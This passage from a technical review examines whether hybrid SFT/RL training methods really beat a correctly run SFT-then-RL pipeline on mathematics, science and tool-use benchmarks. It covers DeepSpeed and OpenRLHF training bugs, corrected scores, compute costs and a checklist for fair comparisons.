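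No single share of clipped tokens is healthy in every case. Lv and colleagues point out that GSPO, a variant of GRPO, clips far more tokens than GRPO and still trains more efficiently. A change in the share within one run is therefore more informative than a difference between methods.

Because papers often report the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, the final benchmark score may not show that training collapsed. Zhong and colleagues reported this checkpoint for LUFFY on the 14-billion-parameter model. It scored 44.8, only 1.1 points below MOER, even though the run had collapsed midway.

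## Comparing a hybrid with a correctly run two-stage pipeline

A hybrid may outperform the two-stage pipeline because the hybrid is good or because the pipeline was trained badly. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that software bugs had weakened the SFT stage in several of the best-known comparisons. They fixed the bugs, kept the SFT settings from the LUFFY and ReLIFT baselines, and ran SFT followed by RL on the same data. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this pipeline averaged 57.0 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best published hybrid.

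A bug in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many GPUs, made the optimizer ignore most of each batch. A second bug, in OpenRLHF, a training framework that runs on top of DeepSpeed, gave the tokens of short traces too much weight.

### Most of each batch never reached the optimizer

A batch of 64 long traces does not fit into GPU memory. The software splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients up and updates the model after the last one. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once.

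The optimizer also needs memory, because Adam stores running averages for every parameter. Developers short of GPU memory often move these averages, and the update, to the CPU. The software then has to copy the accumulated gradient to the CPU before each update, and the bug was in this step.

The SFT command in *LUFFY*, Yan and colleagues' code repository, specifies eight GPUs, a batch of 64 traces, one trace per micro-batch and an offloaded Adam optimizer. Each GPU therefore processed eight traces per update:

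1. The GPU computed the gradient for its first trace, and DeepSpeed copied it to the CPU.
2. The GPU computed the gradients for the other seven traces and added them up correctly, but DeepSpeed never copied the result.
3. Adam updated the model using only the gradient from the first trace.

Across the eight GPUs, 8 of the 64 traces affected the update. Over three passes through the data, each trace affected an update 0.375 times on average. If the order changed between passes, about two thirds of the traces never affected an update (0.875³ ≈ 0.67).

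The resulting gradient was also too small, but Adam rescales each gradient by the size of recent gradients, which cancels most of that error. The lost data probably did more harm, because a gradient from 8 traces is about 2.8 times as noisy as one from 64, and the learning rate was intended for 64.

The amount of data the bug discards depends on the number of GPUs. With 64 GPUs, each would process one trace per update and the bug would discard nothing, but with four it would discard 15 of every 16 traces. Two groups could therefore use identical training settings on different numbers of GPUs and get different baselines.

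DeepSpeed's developers introduced the bug in September 2024 with *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a change meant to repair accumulation with an offloaded optimizer. A commenter on that change pointed out the problem, but the faulty code was still in version 0.18.9, which Limozin and colleagues examined. Their correction to DeepSpeed, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, makes the copy happen after every micro-batch.

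A separate repair, DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, fixed a related fault. If a program computed several gradients per update without setting a number of accumulation steps, the offloaded optimizer kept only the last one. In a test on a tiny network, some parameters were off by about twice the learning rate. Anyone who offloads the optimizer in ZeRO stage 1 or 2 needs a DeepSpeed version with both repairs.

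### Short traces counted too much

The SFT loss for a batch should be the total loss divided by the total number of tokens. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. The two results are equal only if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens.

Suppose one micro-batch holds a trace of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.2, and another holds a trace of 7,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.6:

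$$\text{correct: } \frac{1000\times 0.2 + 7000\times 0.6}{8000} = 0.55, \qquad \text{mean of means: } \frac{0.2+0.6}{2} = 0.40.$$

Both the reported loss and the gradient are wrong. Each token should have a weight of 1/8,000, but the mean of means gives a token in the short trace 1/2,000 and a token in the long trace 1/14,000, a sevenfold difference. DeepSeek-R1 tends to write short traces for easy problems, so the error shifts training towards the problems the model needs least help with.

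The same thing happens across GPUs if each one averages over its own tokens before the software combines the results. The fix is to sum losses and token counts over all micro-batches and GPUs, then divide once. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains the problem with a batch of 16 tokens split into 10 and 6, and NVIDIA designed NeMo RL's loss functions to avoid it.

Limozin and colleagues trace the error to pretraining code, where the shortcut is harmless because the software packs text into sequences of equal length. LLaMA-Factory, another popular framework, had the same bug, as did early versions of verl, the framework that most of the hybrids use. Verl's developers fixed it in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still had it when Limozin and colleagues published.

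Giving every trace equal weight can be a deliberate choice, as in the original GRPO, which averages over each rollout. But in the faulty code the weights also depend on how many traces share a micro-batch and on the number of GPUs, and there is no good reason to want either dependence.

### What the bugs cost

To measure each bug separately, Limozin and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in four versions of OpenRLHF, and also in verl as an independent check. They trained three models per version. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks (all but Minerva) and MMLU-Pro, and the last column gives the standard deviation over the three runs.

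| SFT software | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of six tests | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 25.8 | 85.9 | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 28.7 | 85.5 | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 35.1 | 88.6 | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 34.9 | 89.7 | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 33.6 | 90.0 | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Fixing the optimizer alone recovered 5.1 of the 5.7 points. Fixing the averaging added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the optimizer fix. With three runs each, differences of that size could be due to chance, although the averaging fix did make the training loss visibly steadier. The strongest evidence for the diagnosis is that the repaired OpenRLHF and verl, which implement this separately, ended up 0.2 points apart.

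However, the bugs do not fully explain the published baseline's low score. Yan and colleagues' SFT model averaged 44.4 on the same six tests, 9.6 points below the repaired version. Limozin and colleagues' deliberately buggy runs reached 48.3, which leaves 3.9 points unexplained. The bug was probably not milder in their runs, because they used a single machine with four GPUs, which should discard more data than Yan and colleagues' eight if the micro-batches were the same size. Their scoring was probably not more generous either, since LUFFY scored lower in their evaluation than in the original. Software versions or unreported settings may account for the difference.

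Poorly chosen training settings can weaken a baseline as much as bugs can. For SRFT's SFT baseline, Fu and colleagues used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, a tenth of LUFFY's, and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues ran SFT with those settings in verl, the average fell 5.5 points, from 53.8 to 48.3, about as much as it fell from the two bugs together. SRFT's lead over SFT on these tests shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1 when the better SFT run is the baseline.

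### Why the hybrids escaped

The DeepSpeed optimizer bug affected only the baselines. Research groups trained their hybrids in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, but several trained their SFT baselines in frameworks that do. This also weakened the two-stage baseline, because its RL stage started from the weakened SFT model.

The averaging bug is less one-sided, since early versions of verl also had it. Limozin and colleagues corrected it in LUFFY and ReLIFT before rerunning them. In LUFFY, the fix may have changed the balance between long expert traces and shorter rollouts, and nobody retuned the method afterwards. That could partly explain why their run scored 46.3 rather than the published 50.1.

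The evidence against the baselines differs from one hybrid to the next:

| Hybrid | Source of its SFT baseline | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | OpenRLHF with an offloaded optimizer | Both bugs |
| Prefix-RFT | Scores taken from the LUFFY paper | Both bugs |
| SRFT | Its own run | Learning rate too low |
| ReLIFT | LLaMA-Factory, exact settings unpublished | Averaging bug; optimizer bug suspected |
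| HPT | Its own run, settings not described | Both bugs suspected |

There is some indirect support in the case of HPT. Lv and colleagues reported 44.5 for SFT alone, which is within half a point of LUFFY's baseline and almost 8 points below the corrected one, so that SFT run was weak, whatever the cause.

Limozin and colleagues also list UFT, CHORD, SuperRL and SASR as methods whose baselines may need an audit, but did not examine those baselines. The corrected scores do not carry over directly to those papers. The CHORD experiments, for example, used a different model, far fewer traces and a tuned SFT checkpoint.

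### The corrected scores

The table below gives the published scores for SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT. The scores for LUFFY and ReLIFT come from single runs by Limozin and colleagues, and the table also includes LUFFY's published average for Qwen. The Llama column leaves out AIME 2025 because some of the papers give no score for it.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five tests |
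|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY, published | 50.1 | |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 14.4 |

On Qwen, the pipeline had the best score on four of the six tests. SRFT was 1.1 points ahead on AMC and HPT 2.1 points ahead on Minerva. The pipeline's average varied by only 0.3 points between three complete runs, so its 3.8-point lead over SRFT is well outside that variation. (SRFT keeps a lead on out-of-distribution benchmarks.)

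Most of the improvement over the old baseline came from the SFT stage, where the score rose from 44.1 to 52.2. The RL stage added 4.8 points, compared with 4.1 in the LUFFY paper, but the two RL stages were not the same. Limozin and colleagues reused the 46,000 SFT problems and raised GRPO's upper clipping limit to 1.28. Yan and colleagues used about 49,000 held-out problems from the same collection. Their filter had removed roughly that many, so these were probably the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong or needed more than 8,192 tokens to solve. The old pipeline may therefore have had a second handicap, but it cannot explain much of the gap, because the two RL gains differ by only 0.7 points.

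On Llama, SFT alone beat the best hybrid by 12.4 points, and the full pipeline beat it by 22.2. The RL stage started with a training reward of about 60%, whereas neither LUFFY nor ReLIFT ever passed 30%. On Qwen, the RL stage started above 80%, which neither hybrid reached. The training rewards, but not the benchmark scores, somewhat overstate the pipeline's advantage because the SFT stage had already trained three times on solutions to the same problems.

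The Llama comparison is less controlled than the Qwen one because the runs used different prompts. SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT used a shorter prompt because untrained Llama could not follow the long one. Llama could follow the long prompt after a proper SFT stage, so Limozin and colleagues used it for their own runs, including LUFFY and ReLIFT. A hybrid is at a disadvantage from the first step if the model cannot follow its prompt. But the hybrids scored between 14 and 22 with either prompt, so the prompt is unlikely to be the main cause of such a large gap.

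### Compute

The 57.0 is not a result at equal cost. Limozin and colleagues estimate cost in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $D$ tokens, generating the text takes about $2ND$ operations and training on it takes $6ND$. A rollout therefore costs $8ND$ and an expert trace $6ND$. With $N = 7\times10^9$ and traces of 4,200 tokens, three passes of SFT over 46,000 traces come to

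$$6 \times (7\times10^9) \times 4200 \times 46000 \times 3 \approx 2.4\times10^{19}.$$

Fifty RL steps, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts of 4,200 tokens per problem, add

$$8 \times (7\times10^9) \times 4200 \times 8 \times 128 \times 50 \approx 1.2\times10^{19}.$$

They tested exactly this short pipeline, with a learning rate five times higher than in the full run. They give no total for the full pipeline, but by the same formula, 500 RL steps come to about 12×10¹⁹.

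| Training | FLOPs (×10¹⁹) | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 2.43 | 52.2 |
| SFT, then 50 RL steps | 3.63 | 55.6 |
| LUFFY, 500 steps | 6.65 | 50.1 published, 46.3 rerun |
| ReLIFT, 500 steps | 8.76 | 48.8 rerun |
| SFT, then 500 RL steps | about 14.5 | 57.0 |

The full pipeline uses more than twice as much compute as LUFFY, so its score alone does not show which method is better for a fixed compute budget. The short pipeline is much stronger evidence, because it beat LUFFY's published score by 5.5 points with 55% of the compute. Two thirds of that compute went into SFT. With LUFFY's compute budget, a developer could run about 175 RL steps after SFT.

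FLOPs probably understate how much time the short pipeline saves. Generation produces tokens one at a time, so it uses a GPU less efficiently than training does. At the assumed lengths, the short pipeline generates about 215 million tokens and LUFFY about 990 million.

Yan and colleagues argued the opposite from measured training time. LUFFY took 616 GPU-hours and their two-stage run took 1,040. SFT accounted for only 192 of those hours, and the RL stage took the rest because a model fresh from SFT writes much longer rollouts. Any pipeline with a full-length RL stage has this overhead. When they extended LUFFY to 860 steps to match the 1,040 hours, its average rose by only 0.3 points, to 50.4, so matching budgets at the higher level would probably not change which method scores higher.

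### Unequal use of the traces

The pipeline also used the expert data more heavily. SFT trained on every trace three times, for a total of 138,000 uses. LUFFY used expert traces 64,000 times, an average of about 1.4 times each, and gave most expert tokens a much lower weight. Some of the pipeline's lead may come from this extra repetition rather than from the separation into stages.

LUFFY's extended run, the best available check, used 110,000 traces, or about 2.4 per problem, and produced that gain of 0.3 points. More exposure to traces at LUFFY's token weights evidently does little. No one has published the reverse test on this dataset, which would cut the SFT stage to 1.4 passes and follow it with the usual RL. The shorter SFT stage would probably hurt performance, as a single pass did in the CHORD experiments.

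This hardly matters to a developer, because extra passes of SFT take little compute and a method that can use them has a practical advantage. But the experiments do not isolate the effect of mixing the two signals, so they leave open the scientific question of whether mixing is worse in itself.

### What remains untested

Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each because of the cost. They argue that the gaps are much larger than the variation between their own runs, but they measured that variation on SFT and the two-stage pipeline. Hybrids may well vary more, since many reruns of them have become unstable or collapsed. Zhong and colleagues later reran both hybrids and got 48.6 for ReLIFT, which is almost identical to Limozin and colleagues' figure, and 48.4 for LUFFY, which is 2.1 points higher. These scores and the originally published ones are all well below 57.0, so the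 conclusion for Qwen does not depend on the reruns.

Limozin and colleagues overturn the claim that hybrids improve on SFT followed by RL. Their study gives no direct reason to doubt that hybrids improve on plain RL, because the optimizer bug did not affect RL-only baselines and they trained none of their own.

A hybrid could still help as the second stage. Limozin and colleagues point out that none of the papers they evaluated starts a hybrid from a properly trained SFT model, since the hybrids were meant to avoid a separate stage. The gain might be small on the usual dataset, because Qwen solves about 80% of its training attempts after SFT. LUFFY would therefore give the expert traces little weight, and methods that imitate only after eight failures would seldom imitate. A harder set of problems, on which the model often fails even after SFT, would be a better test.

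These results all come from mathematics experiments with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and about 46,000 traces. Limozin and colleagues did not train on code or general reasoning.

The ranking of two methods can also change with further training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, a paper from October 2026, compares staged training with unified runs in which midtraining data (material normally used between pretraining and RL) makes up a constant 2% or 5% of the mathematics training. All the models then went through identical RL on 20,000 questions from subjects such as physics, business and history. The unified models started with lower accuracy than the staged one but were ahead after 3,000 updates, although the 5% model ended slightly behind on pass@64. This kind of unified training differs from LUFFY and HPT, but the result is a reason to be careful about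 choosing a method by its score at the end of one stage if more training will follow.

### Old baselines in new papers

The weak baselines are still in use. In October 2026, six months after the correction, Zhong and colleagues compared MOER with LUFFY's original baselines, including scores of 44.1 for SFT and 48.2 for SFT followed by RL. Their baseline scores match LUFFY's to the decimal on all nine benchmarks, so they evidently did not rerun these baselines, although they did rerun the competing hybrids. They do not cite Limozin and colleagues' paper.

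MOER's average of 49.1 is 3.1 points below corrected SFT alone and 7.9 below the corrected pipeline. The correction doesn't affect the comparison between MOER and the other hybrids, because Zhong and colleagues trained those hybrids themselves.

Zhong and colleagues' test with many attempts per problem may have the same weakness. With 256 attempts on AIME 2025, MOER solved 66.7% of the problems and the SFT model 60.5%, a difference of about two problems out of 30. They take this as a sign that MOER expands the range of problems the model can solve. If the SFT model in that test was the old one, a correctly run SFT model might do as well as MOER.

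A weak baseline can spread through released models as well as copied tables. Yan and colleagues list their SFT and two-stage models for download in *LUFFY*, so a researcher who evaluates those models afresh will get new numbers from the same faulty training. The groups that developed the hybrids do not seem to have replied publicly to the correction.

Limozin and colleagues call SFT followed by RL today's standard approach for reasoning models, and credit its spread to DeepSeek-R1 and to Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training project. Its popularity shows that the approach works at scale, but is weaker evidence against hybrids, because a developer can adopt a familiar approach without testing the alternative.

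### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Check gradient accumulation before training anything. Process one batch of traces with very different lengths all at once, then in micro-batches, with and without offloading. The full gradients should agree up to rounding error. It is not enough to compare their size, because in Limozin and colleagues' runs only the optimizer bug changed the gradient norm.
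2. Reproduce a known SFT score. With a batch of 64, a peak learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, cosine decay and three passes over OpenR1-Math-46k-8192, Qwen2.5-Math-7B should average about 52 on the six mathematics benchmarks. If it gets 44, look for a fault before going further.
3. Tune both sides equally. Try several learning rates and numbers of passes for SFT, give the hybrid about as many trial runs, and choose all settings on validation problems that are not part of the benchmarks.
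4. Use the same RL problems, prompt, answer checker, length limit and clipping limits for the hybrid and for the pipeline's second stage.
5. Include RL alone and SFT alone. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether a hybrid benefits from mixing or just from having expert traces.
6. Compare at more than one budget, including a short RL stage of about 50 steps after SFT. Report FLOPs, GPU-hours and the number of times each method used each trace.
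7. Train each method at least three times, with new seeds for SFT as well as RL. Report the final checkpoint along with the best one, so that a late collapse stays visible.
8. Start the hybrid from the finished SFT model as well, and compare it with the same number of plain RL steps from that model.
9. Repeat the comparison on a model with little mathematical pretraining, such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the choice of method made the largest difference.
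10. Rerun the baselines, or mark every score copied from another paper and check whether that paper's SFT software had either bug.

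## Testing whether the gains carry over to other subjects and tasks

The corrected two-stage pipeline beats the hybrids on mathematics, but a developer might still choose a hybrid if it did better on other subjects or tasks, as several papers claim hybrids do. Yan and colleagues argue that SFT teaches superficial imitation, which lowers scores on other subjects, and Zhong and colleagues attribute the pipeline's poor results on those subjects to overfitting during SFT.

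### What the three tests measure

The evidence comes mostly from three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (1,172 school science questions), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions from 14 subjects). Random guessing would score about 25% on the first two and 11% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options.

Training on mathematics cannot teach a model biology. If its biology score rises, the model may be making better use of what it learned in pretraining, for example by reasoning for longer, or it may just have learned to answer in the required form. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 18.2 on ARC-Challenge and 11.1 on GPQA-Diamond. Both scores are below random guessing, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable. The prompt asks for reasoning in a marked section and a final answer in a box, and every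 training method gives the model practice at this. A large gain over the starting model is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

"Out-of-distribution" is also a generous label for MMLU-Pro. About 11% of its questions are mathematics, and another 28% are physics, chemistry or engineering.

GPQA-Diamond has so few questions that the standard error of a score near 40 is about 3.5 points, compared with 1.2 for ARC-Challenge and 0.5 for MMLU-Pro. Papers usually average the three scores equally, so one GPQA question counts as much as 60 MMLU-Pro questions.

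### LUFFY's 6.2-point advantage

These are Yan and colleagues' scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. OpenReasoner-Zero is an RL model from another group, trained on different data.

| Training | ARC-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| SFT alone | 75.2 | 24.7 | 42.7 | 47.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 72.4 | 24.2 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| SFT and RL losses added | 71.2 | 23.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
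| OpenReasoner-Zero | 66.2 | 29.8 | 58.7 | 51.6 |
| RL alone | 82.3 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 57.3 |
| LUFFY, 500 steps | 80.5 | 39.9 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, 860 steps | 81.8 | 49.0 | 54.7 | 61.8 |

The 6.2-point advantage in the paper's abstract is LUFFY's lead over OpenReasoner-Zero. That ranking depends on weighting the benchmarks equally. If every question counted equally instead, OpenReasoner-Zero would average 58.9 and LUFFY 55.2, because OpenReasoner-Zero has the best MMLU-Pro score in the table.

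LUFFY scored only 0.5 points higher on average than plain RL with the same data and reward. It was 3.7 points higher on MMLU-Pro, but 1.8 lower on ARC-Challenge and 0.5 lower, or one question, on GPQA-Diamond. The MMLU-Pro gain is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. However, each method was trained only once, and some of the gain may come from the quantitative subjects.

The longer LUFFY run scored 4 points higher, but three quarters of that gain came from GPQA-Diamond, where it answered 18 more questions correctly. Its mathematics average barely changed with the extra training.

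The hybrid's large leads are over the methods that use SFT. It beats SFT alone by 10.3 points and the two-stage pipeline by 13.0. (The paper's text gives the second gap as 16.1, which doesn't match its table.) These leads are the main evidence for the claim that hybrids generalize better, and both depend on an SFT model that software bugs had weakened.

### The same comparison with a sound baseline

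Limozin and colleagues tested their corrected models on the same three benchmarks. The table also includes published scores for the hybrids and scores from the team's reruns of two of those hybrids.

| Training | ARC-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 82.5 | 24.6 | 50.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 RL steps | 84.0 | 39.6 | 53.9 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 RL steps | 84.0 | 40.6 | 55.1 | 59.9 |
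| LUFFY, rerun | 81.4 | 41.8 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 80.7 | 36.7 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| ReLIFT, published | 81.6 | 43.1 | 53.9 | 59.5 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 84.0 | 39.1 | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| HPT, published | 81.6 | 42.9 | 52.5 | 59.0 |
| SRFT, published | 85.3 | 46.4 | 55.9 | 62.5 |

The pipeline's average is 15.1 points higher than in the LUFFY paper, so there is no longer a general case against the pipeline. Only SRFT and the 860-step LUFFY run score higher, mostly because of GPQA-Diamond. SRFT leads the pipeline by 1.3 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 5.8 on GPQA-Diamond, where the gap amounts to 11 or 12 questions. The 860-step LUFFY run scores lower than the pipeline on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. SRFT may well have a small real advantage, but confirming it would take repeated runs and a larger science test.

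It is also unclear how much hybrids add to plain RL on these subjects. When Zhong and colleagues reran the hybrids, LUFFY and ReLIFT both averaged 57.3, CHORD 57.4 and Prefix-RFT 55.9. Their own method, MOER, averaged 59.0. Plain RL averaged 57.3 in the LUFFY paper, so most of the reruns did no better. But Fu and colleagues ran plain RL with the same model and dataset, and it averaged only 49.7. SRFT therefore leads plain RL by 12.8 points with their baseline, or by 5.2 with the LUFFY paper's.

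### Does SFT do lasting harm?

All three studies that trained an SFT model reported GPQA-Diamond scores near the level of random guessing: 24.7 for Yan and colleagues, 25.8 for Fu and colleagues, and 24.6 for Limozin and colleagues. Fixing the bugs raised scores on the other two benchmarks by more than 7 points each but did not improve the GPQA-Diamond score, so the weakness seems to come from SFT on these traces rather than from the bugs.

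RL then reversed most of this loss. In the corrected pipeline, 50 steps of RL with a higher learning rate raised the score from 24.6 to 39.6, and a separate 500-step run reached 40.6. The 50-step run used only 6,400 mathematics problems, which cannot have retaught the model graduate-level chemistry, so the knowledge must have survived SFT in a form the model could not use reliably. Fu and colleagues saw a similar recovery, to 37.9.

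Unfinished answers are one possible explanation. The evaluators cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, and a model newly trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning may often hit that limit on hard questions. If it finished 60% of its answers and got 41% of those right, it would score about 25%, the same as random guessing. RL would quickly correct this, because an unfinished solution receives no reward. Counting the unfinished answers before and after RL would test this explanation.

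A low score right after SFT is therefore a poor reason to reject the two-stage pipeline. Three passes over these 46,000 traces do not seem to be enough SFT to cause the problem Chu and colleagues warn about, where RL can no longer repair the model.

Scores do not always recover, though. In Yan and colleagues' pipeline, the GPQA-Diamond score stayed at 24.2 after RL and the MMLU-Pro score fell by 5 points. The weakened SFT model, the different RL problems or the tighter clipping could each be responsible. In the TSRL experiments, agents that learned a second task through SFT and then RL also lost 4 to 6 points on the first task, while LUFFY and plain RL lost almost nothing. This result is better evidence for hybrids than the three benchmarks, because the experiments tested a skill the model had before the new training.

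### Scores far below guessing

Zhong and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, a general model that already follows instructions, with three hybrids:

| Training | ARC-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 2.7 | 1.0 | 60.7 | 21.5 |
| ReLIFT | 89.9 | 32.3 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| MOER | 89.1 | 43.4 | 59.0 | 63.8 |

The MOER paper calls LUFFY's result a "severe performance collapse" and presents it as evidence that MOER preserves general abilities better. It does not discuss answer format, which is a much more likely cause of the low result.

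LUFFY got 2 of the 198 GPQA questions right, far fewer than random guessing would get, so the checker probably couldn't read most of its answers. A loss of science knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because LUFFY also had the best score of the three on MMLU-Pro, which includes university-level physics, chemistry and biology. It is unclear why the checker could read its answers on MMLU-Pro but not on the other two tests, but the prompts or the code that extracts answers may differ between benchmarks.

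MOER leads the average by 42 points, but without those two tests only MMLU-Pro remains, and there it trails by 1.7 points. An unreadable answer is still a failure for anyone whose software has to parse it, but a clearer prompt or a little more training may fix it. Reading twenty of LUFFY's ARC-Challenge responses would probably show whether its answers were wrong or only unreadable.

Comparing scores on each benchmark is useful because a single benchmark can account for the difference between two averages. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MOER averaged 40.6 and LUFFY 39.0, but the whole difference came from ARC-Challenge. The two models tied on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

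### MMLU-Pro subject by subject

CHORD's developers, Zhang and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and broke its MMLU-Pro score down by subject.

| Training | Mathematics | Physics | Biology | Psychology | Law | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 23.8 | 11.7 | 24.7 |
| Best SFT checkpoint | 59.3 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 31.7 | 13.9 | 38.4 |
| Best SFT checkpoint, then RL | 62.1 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 51.8 | 26.3 | 51.3 |
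| RL alone | 57.9 | 52.2 | 58.6 | 44.7 | 18.4 | 45.8 |
| LUFFY | 54.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 45.1 | 24.3 | 44.0 |
| CHORD, decaying $\mu$ | 64.0 | 54.8 | 43.4 | 32.0 | 18.7 | 43.3 |
| CHORD, token weights | 68.5 | 61.7 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 30.9 | 56.2 |

Answer format matters here too. RL on mathematics more than doubled the biology score, although the training data contained no biology. The prompt described the model as an assistant for solving mathematics problems, even when the question was about law, and the model had to answer with the number of the correct option. All the training problems had integer answers, so the model had already practised giving this kind of answer.

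Among the trained models, CHORD with a decaying $\mu$ beat RL alone by 6 points on mathematics but trailed it by 15 on biology and 13 on psychology. The best SFT checkpoint was similarly uneven across subjects, but further training with RL on mathematics raised its psychology score by 20 points. This looks like the recovery on GPQA-Diamond. The decaying schedule keeps a small amount of imitation until the end of the run, which may have kept CHORD from recovering in the same way.

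The two-stage pipeline did better overall than RL alone, LUFFY and the decaying version of CHORD. Zhang and colleagues ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, one of the affected frameworks, so a corrected pipeline might do better still.

Only CHORD with token weights beat the pipeline, scoring 4.9 points higher overall and leading in every subject. This is the clearest result in favour of a hybrid on general knowledge, plausibly because the method gives very little weight to improbable expert tokens. The advantage may not carry over to other models. In Zhong and colleagues' rerun on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CHORD scored 51.4 on MMLU-Pro, slightly below LUFFY's 52.2. When they put CHORD's expert loss into MOER, the average on the three general benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 56.5, while the mathematics average changed by only 0.2 points.

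### Training on other tasks

A method can also work outside mathematics if the model trains directly on the new task. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to call software functions and tested it on BFCL, a benchmark that checks whether a model chooses the right function and gives it the right arguments.

| Training | BFCL score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| One pass of SFT | 34.0 |
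| Best SFT checkpoint | 69.8 |
| One pass of SFT, then RL | 77.2 |
| Best SFT checkpoint, then RL | 76.1 |
| RL alone | 77.1 |
| SRFT | 73.6 |
| SASR | 74.7 |
| LUFFY | 76.1 |
| CHORD, decaying $\mu$ | 77.6 |
| CHORD, token weights | 78.5 |

Expert traces added little here. The best hybrid beat RL alone by 1.4 points, and three of the five hybrids did worse than RL. LUFFY and SRFT need a trace for every RL problem, so they used 5,000 traces, ten times as many as CHORD. A single pass of SFT lowered the score by 12 points, but RL then raised it above its starting level.

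The choice of expert mattered about as much as the choice of method. The two-stage pipeline's score rose from 76.1 to 77.7 when it used traces from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues consider weaker than DeepSeek-R1 but closer in style to the model being trained. This score was within 0.6 points of that of the token-weighted version of CHORD trained on the same traces.

On a second model, Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, the harm from SFT lasted through RL. SFT cut the score from 49.5 to 29.6, and RL then raised it only to 52.1, compared with 58.9 for RL alone and 61.6 for CHORD with token weights. This small model activates only 1.1 billion parameters per token, so DeepSeek-R1's traces may have been too difficult for it to imitate. For such a model, this result is a reason to at least compare the SFT-then-RL pipeline with plain RL before keeping the SFT stage.

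Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using another language model to judge the answers because no program could check them. RL alone scored 76.8, and the two versions of CHORD scored 80.6 and 81.3. The CHORD models produced much longer answers, which a judge model may score higher whether or not they are more accurate. The comparison also had no two-stage run, so the gain may come from using expert data at all rather than from combining the two methods in a single stage.

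The programming experiment by Zhong and colleagues has a similar gap, as it included no comparison with plain RL, SFT or the two-stage pipeline. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B on 13,000 competition problems with expert solutions and rewarded programs that passed the public test cases. They removed those cases from the prompts so that the model could not write code that just reproduced the expected outputs. On LiveCodeBench-CPP, a test of C++ programming, MOER solved 38.3% of the problems and LUFFY 33.8%. MOER looks better than LUFFY on code, but it remains unknown whether either improves on the simpler methods.

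### Finding varied solutions at higher temperatures

Yan and colleagues also tested whether their models could still find varied solutions. They gave each model eight attempts at every AIME 2024 and AMC problem (pass@8), at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.1, a model nearly always writes its most likely next token, so the eight attempts are very similar. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied but causes more mistakes.

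LUFFY and the SFT model did about equally well at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature rose, LUFFY and plain RL solved more problems, while the SFT model solved fewer. Yan and colleagues conclude that the SFT model cannot explore.

There are simpler explanations. Both RL methods generated their rollouts at a temperature of 1.0 and were rewarded for solutions that succeeded at that temperature, while SFT never trains on the model's own samples. Long solutions also give mistakes more chances to occur. If each token had a 0.02% chance of introducing a fatal mistake, 55% of 3,000-token solutions would avoid one, but only 37% of 5,000-token solutions would. The SFT model may therefore produce varied solutions but still fail to finish them correctly. It was also the model that the bugs had weakened.

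Other evidence contradicts the stronger conclusion. Matsutani and colleagues found that SFT increases the number of distinct correct solutions. In Zhong and colleagues' test on AIME 2025, the SFT model solved slightly more problems than LUFFY and MOER with up to 16 attempts, and fell behind only at 32 or more. Both tests included RL alone but not the two-stage pipeline. The pipeline's RL stage also samples at a temperature of 1.0, so it may fix the SFT model's weakness at high temperatures, as it did on GPQA-Diamond.

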